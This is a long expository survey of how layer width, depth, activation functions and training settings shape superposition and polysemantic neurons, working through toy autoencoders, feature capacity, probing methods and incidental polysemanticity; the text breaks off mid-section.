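# How width, depth and activation functions affect the way neural networks store features

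## Features, neurons and the architectural choices at issue

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training fits to data. The function works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer multiplies its input list by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Many layers then apply an activation function to the results. A common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the list produced by a layer with an activation function. The width of a layer is its number of coordinates, and the depth of a network is its number of layers.

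Researchers who try to work out what a trained network computes often start with its neurons. Some image classifiers contain neurons that detect curves. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". A neuron that responds to only one feature is called dedicated, or monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The designer chooses the width, depth and activation function before training, which raises the question of how far these choices determine which kind of neuron training produces.

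### Two widths in a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers (short for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write what an MLP layer adds to the stream as

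W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream vector. The matrix W₁ maps it to a vector with many more coordinates, the activation function σ acts on each coordinate, and W₂ maps the result back to the original number of coordinates. The constants b₁ and b₂ shift the values. A transformer's neurons are the coordinates of the vector that σ outputs.

A transformer has two widths, the length of the residual stream and the number of neurons in an MLP layer, and a claim about "width" may be true of only one of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports total MLP neuron counts for Pythia, an open family of language models. The 70-million-parameter model has about 12,000 across all layers, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000.

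No activation function acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the outputs. The same rotation would change the outputs of an MLP layer, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. The layer's coordinates therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out and that features may line up with.

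Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that are enough for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to make verbs agree with their subjects while every other unit stays at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. This is good evidence that the neuron axes are meaningful, but weaker evidence that neurons are dedicated to single features, since a neuron that matters for verb agreement may also matter for many other tasks.

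### Features as directions

A feature is usually described as a direction in the space of a layer's values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) represents the vector in a layer as the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength in the current input. Barez and colleagues regard this as useful but only approximate, because some quantities in trained models lie along curves or spread over several dimensions. Most work on architecture still assumes that features are directions.

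Suppose a layer has two neurons, one dedicated to the feature "French" and the other to "about law". French then has the direction (1, 0) and law has the direction (0, 1). A text that is French at strength 2 and about law at strength 1 gives the vector (2, 1). The dot product of this vector with each feature's direction recovers that feature's strength, which is 2 for French and 1 for law.

If a third feature, "contains code", is added, at least two of the three directions must overlap, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The most even arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A text that is French at strength 1 and has neither of the other features gives readings of 1, −0.5 and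 −0.5. The two readings of −0.5 are interference, the error in reading one feature caused by others whose directions overlap with it. Applying a ReLU to the readings removes this interference completely. When French and law are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two features is read at half its strength. When all three features are present equally, the vector is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no method of reading could distinguish the two texts.

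This is called superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Whether it helps depends on feature sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is present. Suppose each of the three occurs independently in 1 text in 100. Two or more then coincide in about 3 texts in 10,000, and the reading with a ReLU is wrong only in those texts. Leaving out the third feature would cause an error in 1 text in 100. Without the ReLU, superposition loses this advantage, because the values of −0.5 appear whenever any feature is present. Elhage and colleagues make the general point for their toy models that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, while one with a ReLU can if the features are sparse enough.

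### Overlap and alignment are separate questions

If we return to two features and turn both directions by 45 degrees, French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and law along (−0.71, 0.71). The text with strengths 2 and 1 now gives (0.71, 2.12). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular and the dot products still give exactly 2 and 1, so there is no interference and no superposition.

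Knowing whether feature directions overlap does not tell us whether they line up with neurons. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) illustrate rotation and overlap as two causes of polysemantic neurons, but study only overlap. Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions because a rotation changes what each neuron responds to without changing the dot products between features.

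If a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average, as Gurnee and colleagues argue by simple counting. The converse does not hold, because a neuron can be polysemantic for several reasons. The features may overlap, or they may be rotated relative to the neurons. Random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron by chance, even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

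The literature does not always distinguish superposition from polysemanticity, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) report "more monosemantic" models and explain that they mean models with less superposition. They state that neurons remain polysemantic when features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. Their result therefore concerns how much features overlap, not how many neurons are dedicated to a single feature.

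Rotation is harmless in the residual stream but not always in an MLP layer. In the rotated example, a text about law alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU on the neurons turns this into (0, 0.71), and the readings become 0.5 for law and 0.5 for French, even though the text contains no French.

### What theory predicts for each choice

Seven architectural choices could affect overlap, alignment or both. Most of the predictions come from small models or from informal argument.

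- A wider MLP layer has more room to share out, so on the account of Scherlis and colleagues more of the important features should get a dimension to themselves, though extra neurons may also simply go to extra features.
- A wider residual stream should weaken interference without ending superposition: in the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), where superposition is strong, the prediction error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.
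- Greater depth gives more steps in which to build features from other features, but with a fixed number of parameters it costs width, a trade-off that *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) takes as its starting point, so the prediction depends on what one holds constant.
- An activation function that lets large values in a layer suppress small ones should push features onto single neurons, because a feature that is spread thinly over many neurons shrinks.
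- Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, should partly undo that push when it comes after the activation function, since it scales the shrunken values up again.
- Lower connection density, with the same number of nonzero weights spread over more neurons, should make it rarer for two features to meet at one neuron, according to Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*.
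- Expert routing sends each input to a few of several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and features that go to different experts cannot interfere, so Chaudhari and colleagues expect less overlap as the active fraction of experts shrinks.

The predictions for activation functions and normalisation mainly concern alignment, while those for residual width and routing concern overlap. An experiment can test one of these predictions only if its measure responds to the property that the prediction concerns.

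### Feature capacity

The cleanest measure of overlap is feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Scherlis and colleagues define it as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, only the term for i itself survives and Cᵢ is 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees, each feature has 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension have ½ each. A feature with no direction at all counts as 0.

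The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its width. The three features at ⅔, for example, add up to exactly 2, the number of neurons. Scherlis and colleagues also interpret Cᵢ as the squared correlation between a feature's true strength and its value as read back by dot product, for independent features of equal variance. This helps explain the limit, because a layer with m numbers can account linearly for at most m features' worth of variance. Once the capacities add up to m, an extra feature can gain capacity only if other features lose some.

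Capacity does not measure whether features align with neurons. In the rotated example, both features have a capacity of 1 even though both neurons are polysemantic. Capacity also does not account for how the network reads its features. A ReLU perfectly recovers the three features with a capacity of ⅔ as long as they occur one at a time. Finally, calculating capacity requires the directions wᵢ, which are known in a toy model but have to be estimated in a language model, so it is mostly a tool for small networks.

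### k-sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes to measure how widely features are spread across neurons in trained language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's internal values whether a feature is present, and a k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons. A feature's representation is concentrated if k = 1 is enough and spread out if accuracy climbs only as k grows. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with k from 256 down to 1, and scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

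A neuron can reliably indicate one concept and still respond to others. The same study looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", but not to either word in other contexts. Many neurons separated these cases almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The probe's score could not reflect these responses because the probe had never been given those phrases. A similar problem arises with rare features. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

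Needing several neurons to read a feature is also ambiguous. The feature may be in superposition, or it may be a compound of simpler features that each have a dedicated neuron. For example, "living female soccer player" might need one neuron for living, one for female and one for soccer. Rotation alone has the same effect, as in the two-neuron example, where reading French exactly requires both neurons. So k-sparse probing measures how concentrated a feature is, which is relevant to whether it aligns with individual neurons, but gives only indirect evidence of overlap.

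### Rating a neuron by its strongest examples

The third measure is human judgment. In Elhage and colleagues' work on softmax linear units, some of the paper's authors rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. One of the three evaluators marked about 20% of the neurons in ordinary models as interpretable, while the other two each marked about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak firings.

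The main problem with the method is that a neuron's strongest examples don't show what it responds to when it fires weakly. The authors later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the metric, especially as a guide for architectural experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the 20 strongest examples of one phrase neuron in Pythia, 16 were the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". The neuron is thoroughly polysemantic, but it would have passed under the evaluators' rule because 16 out of 20 is 80%.

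The meaning a neuron seems to have can also depend on the text used to test it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, whose strongest examples suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets: a collection of sentences, a set drawn from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. Many other neurons behaved in the same way. If a change of architecture raises the share of neurons judged "interpretable", it may therefore have made more neurons respond to a single feature, or it may have made only their strongest responses more consistent.

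## Width in small networks whose features are known

All three measures are hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which features a trained network has. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. Each input is a list of n random numbers, each of which counts as one feature, and a small network has to compress the list into m numbers and then reproduce it. The experimenter sets both n and m, and can therefore change the width, m, and see what happens to each feature.

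### The autoencoder

A network that learns to reproduce its own input is an autoencoder. This one computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Multiplying the input x by W gives the m hidden values. Multiplying those by Wᵀ gives one reading per feature, which is the dot product of the hidden values with that feature's direction. The constants b and the ReLU then reduce the errors in the readings. No activation function acts on the hidden values, so this hidden layer resembles a transformer's residual stream rather than an MLP layer, and its width is measured in dimensions rather than neurons.

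Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. (Elhage and colleagues note that the uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice.) Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance weight Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the weights were 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before it.

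Without the ReLU, the network always learned the five most important features, gave each its own perpendicular direction and dropped the other fifteen. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for the linear network's loss, adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1, and the second grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear network, adding a sixth feature never reduces the first sum by more than it increases the second. With a ReLU, negative dot products add nothing to the second sum when only one feature is present. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive readings for absent features, though it slightly shrinks the readings for features that are present.

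When the features were always present, the network with the ReLU learned the same five features as the linear one. As the features became rarer, it began to store some of the less important ones too, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. When they were very rare, all the stored features overlapped, including the most important. The results looked similar in a larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

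### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two equally important features and a single dimension. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other.

The network could give the features opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are exact when at most one feature is present. If the features have values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6. Since both outputs have this error, and both features are present with probability p², the expected loss is p²/3.

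Alternatively, the network could store one feature exactly and drop the other. The best output for the dropped feature is its average value, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.8, the loss from sharing is twice the loss from dropping a feature (0.213 against 0.107), and at p = 0.1 it is about a ninth (0.0033 against 0.0308).

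With two dimensions, the two features no longer have to share one, so the network can store both exactly and the loss is zero for any p. But when the features are rare, the extra dimension reduces the loss very little. At p = 0.01 the reduction is p²/3, or about 1/30,000. Using the new dimension for a feature the network had not yet stored would reduce the loss about a hundred times as much. This suggests that in a larger network with many features not yet stored, extra width will mostly go to new features rather than to separating the old ones.

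The 4/7 threshold is specific to this set-up. Shi and colleagues study the same case with features that are either on or off, and find that sharing is better below 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the average instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. Training can also adjust the biases and the lengths of the directions, which shifts the threshold somewhat.

In a third arrangement, the two features share nearly the same direction, with lengths of about 0.71. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly, in a comment published with the original paper, and found that this arrangement can be the best solution when both features are common and important. Both outputs are then the average of the two values, so they don't show which feature was present. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network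 drops one feature and uses a bias.

### Dropped, dedicated or shared

If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 when they share the dimension and I(p/3 − p²/4) when the network drops the second feature. Sharing therefore beats dropping the second feature when I is above 2p/(4 − 5p), and by symmetry it beats dropping the first when I is below (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.5 the features share the dimension if I is between 0.67 and 1.5, and at p = 0.1 the range is 0.057 to 17.5. Outside the range, the network represents only the more important feature.

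A chart of these three outcomes against sparsity and importance is called a phase diagram, a term borrowed from physics. Elhage and colleagues drew one from formulas of this kind and another by training ten networks at each point, with importance ranging from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is present ranging from 1 to 0.01. Both diagrams showed the same three regions, with abrupt boundaries. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar diagram, except that the third feature could also get its own dimension while the other two shared one. Replacing the ReLU with another activation function changes the shape of the regions.

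The trained diagram shows the arrangements that training found, which may not be the best ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis describe training networks with six features in two dimensions from 200 random starts at each of many sparsity levels. When features were very rare, the best solution they knew was a regular hexagon, but the networks seldom reached it. Often one or more features began with a small weight and a large negative bias and then stayed unused. The absence of a feature from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the layer had no room for it.

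### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues extend the analysis to many features by treating a layer's capacity as a fixed total to be divided among them. A feature's marginal value is how much the loss falls per unit of capacity when the feature gets slightly more. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so all features with fractional capacity must have the same marginal value. A feature whose marginal value is above this shared level even at capacity 1 gets a full dimension, while one whose marginal value is below it even at capacity 0 gets no capacity.

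To get numerical results, they analysed a network whose neurons square their inputs. The target is the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, so its kurtosis k is the average of x⁴. Whether it helps for features to share neurons depends on k, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

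If k is below 3, each increase in a feature's capacity is worth more than the last, so the best allocation gives the most important features one dimension each and the rest none. This allocation is still optimal when k is exactly 3, where returns are constant. If k is above 3, returns diminish, and features whose importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions. The cut-off λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons.

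Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p, and its values when present are uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis k is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 for the two-feature autoencoder, although the two networks have different tasks and activation functions.

Width enters the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues through λ. Suppose six features are each present 10% of the time, so that k = 18, and five of them have importance 1. With three neurons, the formulas give the sixth feature a full dimension once its importance reaches about 2.1. With five neurons, an importance of 1.2 is enough. The importance below which the network doesn't store the feature also falls, from 0.18 to 0.12. In this model, a wider layer therefore gives more features their own dimension and leaves out fewer.

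Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold of 3 may not hold for other networks, because it follows from this particular loss and from the features being independent. A feature with a full dimension to itself also does not necessarily have its own neuron here. The output is a sum of squares, which stays the same under any rotation of the neurons, so nothing in the model aligns features with individual neurons.

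Scherlis and colleagues compared their network with the autoencoder numerically and found that both had a region of sharing for rare features, which was larger in the autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder put even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest into superposition, but with five dimensions it did not.

### Hundreds of dimensions

Larger experiments support the idea of a capacity budget. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports 3,200 runs of the autoencoder with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The features' capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions, so the trained networks used almost all the capacity available.

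The number of features a network can store in a given width depends on how rare the features are. In a version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that each stored feature took up one dimension on average when features were common, and half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity levels. They report that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned, as long as features far outnumber dimensions.

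As a network gets wider, it eventually has a direction for every feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied when this happens, using 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 on average were present at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one whose directions had substantial length and one whose directions had almost no length, even though nothing distinguished the features beforehand. As the width grew, more features moved into the first group, until all 10,000 had a direction at a critical width.

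The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once. For this experiment, this gives about 265, up to a constant factor that is around one in theory. A few hundred dimensions can therefore hold 10,000 features, but with a lot of overlap. The number of stored features per dimension was highest near the critical width, so widening a narrow network increased the crowding. Beyond that point, all the features were already stored, so more width reduced the interference, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. The critical width was larger when some features were more common than others.

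When a network has as many dimensions as features, the features should not overlap. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this with 20 features in 20 dimensions. When each feature was present 1% of the time, about 82% of features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps none did, at any sparsity level. The network takes longer to separate rare features because fewer training examples contain them, so if training stops early, slow learning can look like superposition.

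Bal also tabulates the share of dedicated features at two, four and eight features per dimension, but these figures are hard to use because the formula omits a factor of |wᵢ|² from the usual definition of capacity. As a result, it classifies all 160 features in a 20-dimensional layer as dedicated when they are always present, even though their true capacities cannot add up to more than 20. Restoring the factor also explains a supposedly new regime that Bal reports, in which 160 very rare features each score only 0.08 despite having long directions. Their squared length is about 1.40, which gives each a capacity of 0.11, close to an even share of 20/160.

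The outcome depends on weight decay as well as on width and data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* moved its autoencoders between weak and strong superposition by changing the weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero. At a weight decay of 0.1, superposition was weak, and the loss matched the total frequency of the features the network left out. At −1, which pushes weights to grow, superposition was strong.

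### Hidden layers with neurons

The hidden layers described so far have dimensions but no neurons. Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes it more like an MLP layer and lets us ask which features each neuron responds to. The first such network had five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance, and was again trained to reproduce its input. They trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss from each level.

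| Probability that a feature is present | Dedicated neurons | Remaining neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons for 3 features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons for 5 features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons for 6 features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 neurons for 8 features | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | a pair of neurons for each feature | 10 |

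The width is the same in every row, but the number of dedicated neurons goes from five to zero. In the last row, the network uses each of the ten possible pairs of its five neurons for one feature.

This network has a flaw, which its designers acknowledge. Copying an input does not require a ReLU on the hidden layer, so training tends to find ways around it, for example by using biases to keep every neuron in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. They therefore built a second network that has to output the absolute value of each feature. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the natural solution is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

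A network with 40 neurons can handle only 20 of 100 features in this way. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic, mostly those serving the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network still computed useful approximations to the absolute values, which shows that neurons can do some computation on features in superposition as well as store them.

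Many of the neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so anyone who judged them by the examples that activated them most would wrongly conclude that each represented a single feature.

### As many dimensions as classes

Reproducing an input is an unusual task, so it matters whether classifiers behave the same way. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a classifier whose input consists of k groups of numbers, one per class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The input passes through m hidden dimensions without an activation function, and the features are the k classes.

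When the networks had fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions overlapped, and small changes to an input could switch the predicted class without changing the correct one. When the number of dimensions equaled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts to fool it all failed. To separate the effect of crowding from that of size, Stevinson and colleagues also added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, and the networks became steadily easier to fool.

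The result is less clear in image classifiers. The same study placed a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which process images, and measured the average absolute cosine between class directions (0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical or opposite ones). For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten. Part of this drop would occur even with random directions, which average 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The remaining 0.12 may not reflect crowding either, because ten directions spread as far apart as possible have a cosine of −1/9 with each other. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average fell from 0.16 with 20 dimensions to 0.06 with 100, but most of that decline is expected by chance, since the average for random directions falls from 0.18 to 0.08.

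Stevinson and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers without the narrow layer, leaving 384 dimensions for ten classes. With stronger weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the hidden values fell from 29 to 6, and the input changes that fooled the network increasingly followed the pattern of overlap between class directions. Training can therefore confine a wide layer's values to a few dimensions, and interference depends on that smaller number rather than on the layer's full width.

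### Applying the prediction without a feature count

When features are independent and their number, sparsity and importance are known, the effect of width is fairly clear. Extra width mainly adds features up to the critical width, and reduces interference beyond it. Once there is a dimension for every feature, the overlap can disappear. But it is hard to tell which stage a real network has reached without knowing how many features there are, or how many are present at once.

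Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. If every token is a feature, the tokens alone outnumber the dimensions by 31 to 1. Suppose the model could use a million features. If 100 are present at a time, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives a critical width of around 900, so the residual stream could already hold them all and extra width would reduce interference. If 1,000 are present at a time, the critical width is around 6,900, and extra width would be used mainly to store new features. Nobody has good estimates of how many features the model could use or how many are present at a time. Shi and colleagues list counting the features in a trained layer among the open questions, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) is an attempt to measure the crowding without knowing the true features.

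Real features are also not independent. When Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder on two sets of ten features, with all the features in a set always present together, ten dimensions were enough to make the directions within each set almost perpendicular. Most of the overlap was between the sets, where it does less harm. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied records of which words are present in pieces of internet text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They found that the standard account, in which interference is only a problem to minimise, is incomplete for correlated features. Features that occur together can help to reconstruct one another, so overlap does not necessarily mean that a layer is too narrow.

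Elhage and colleagues offer one working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that it is slightly circular. This circularity is a serious problem for studying width, because the definition assumes that a network with enough neurons will dedicate one to each feature, and some small networks develop polysemantic neurons even when they have neurons to spare.

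## Layers with enough neurons for every feature

A network's weights start out random, so by chance one neuron may respond slightly more than any other to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training strengthens useful responses, and that neuron may end up representing both features while other neurons represent none. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, because a low loss does not require it. (*Spectral Superposition* uses "incidental" differently, for features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together.)

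### How two features end up on one neuron

The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives the effect for a version of the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* that has no biases and at least as many hidden values (m) as features (n):

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the hidden values for feature i are the coordinates of its direction wᵢ.

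The hidden layer has no activation function, so it would have no privileged basis without an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute hidden values to the loss. The directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41 respectively. The penalty therefore favours directions along a single axis, which is why one can treat the hidden coordinates as neurons here.

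The loss is

Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

where wᵢₖ is the weight of feature i on neuron k. The first term is the error in reading the feature that is present, and the second is the error from falsely reading features that are absent. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Up to constant factors, this gives

rate of change of wᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²) wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

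The first term lengthens the direction until its length is close to 1. The second pushes apart any two directions with a positive dot product. With enough neurons, this push is weak at the start because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The third shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, whatever its size.

Without the second term, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above λ / (1 − |wᵢ|²). If λ is 0.01 and |wᵢ|² has reached 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. When |wᵢ|² reaches 0.98, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold keeps rising and eliminating weights until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. The number of neurons that a feature uses falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ.

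Suppose two features have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the dot product is positive, and the second term shrinks both weights until at least one of the features no longer uses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so nothing moves the features to different neurons. The neuron ends up with a weight near 1 for one feature and near −1 for the other. The network still represents both features correctly because they never occur together in its input.

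The two directions are then opposite, so each feature has a capacity of only ½, even though the layer has unused dimensions. Incidental polysemanticity in this network therefore comes from overlap between feature directions rather than from rotation.

### Counting the collisions

If a feature's largest starting weight is equally likely to be on any of the m neurons, two given features collide with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is n(n − 1)/(2m). Only about half of these pairs have opposite signs, which leaves n(n − 1)/(4m) that can last. For 100 features, the formulas give:

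| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These are counts of pairs, not neurons. Three features on one neuron make three pairs, so the 49.5 pairs on 100 neurons involve only about 26 neurons.

The team trained networks with n = 256 features and m neurons, where m ranged from 256 to 4,096. After training, the number of polysemantic neurons (those shared by several features) was fairly close to n²/(4m), which is 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. Adding neurons therefore reduces sharing slowly. When features share neurons because there are too few, the sharing can end once there are as many neurons as features. Here, the expected number of shared neurons falls below one only at about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

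*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes but does not test a remedy that takes less compute. The remedy is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Each copy might then take over one of the two features.

A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on showing the network one feature at a time. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, so the reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test this.

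Co-occurrence might separate two features early in training, when each is spread over many neurons, but a fully formed collision could survive even if the features sometimes occur together. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the first gains a small weight δ on the unused second neuron. Because the network uses the same weights to store and to read a feature, the readings change only by an amount proportional to δ². The L1 penalty rises in proportion to δ, so when δ is small enough, the added penalty outweighs any benefit from the changed readings.

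A more serious limitation is that modern networks rarely use L1 penalties on hidden values, as the report acknowledges. Lecomte and colleagues also identify noise in the neurons as a possible cause. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues had found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training networks to handle random noise has the effect of adding three terms to the loss, which make neurons fire rarely and specialise in the features that vary most. Noise can therefore have some of the same effect as an L1 penalty, keeping few neurons active.

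### Different solutions with the same loss

A ReLU neuron cannot represent two features by positive and negative outputs, because its output is never negative. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a layer of such neurons. Their network computes

y = B ReLU(APf + b)

Here f is a list of 512 feature values, and P is a fixed random matrix that compresses them into 64 numbers. Training adjusts A, B and b so that y reproduces f. The 64 numbers represent a transformer's residual stream, and the ReLU neurons represent its MLP layer, so the experimenters could vary the number of neurons without changing how tightly the features were compressed in the input. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an average of eight were present at a time.

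Each neuron was tested on one feature at a time, at strength 1. It counted as dedicated if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9% of its total response to all 512.

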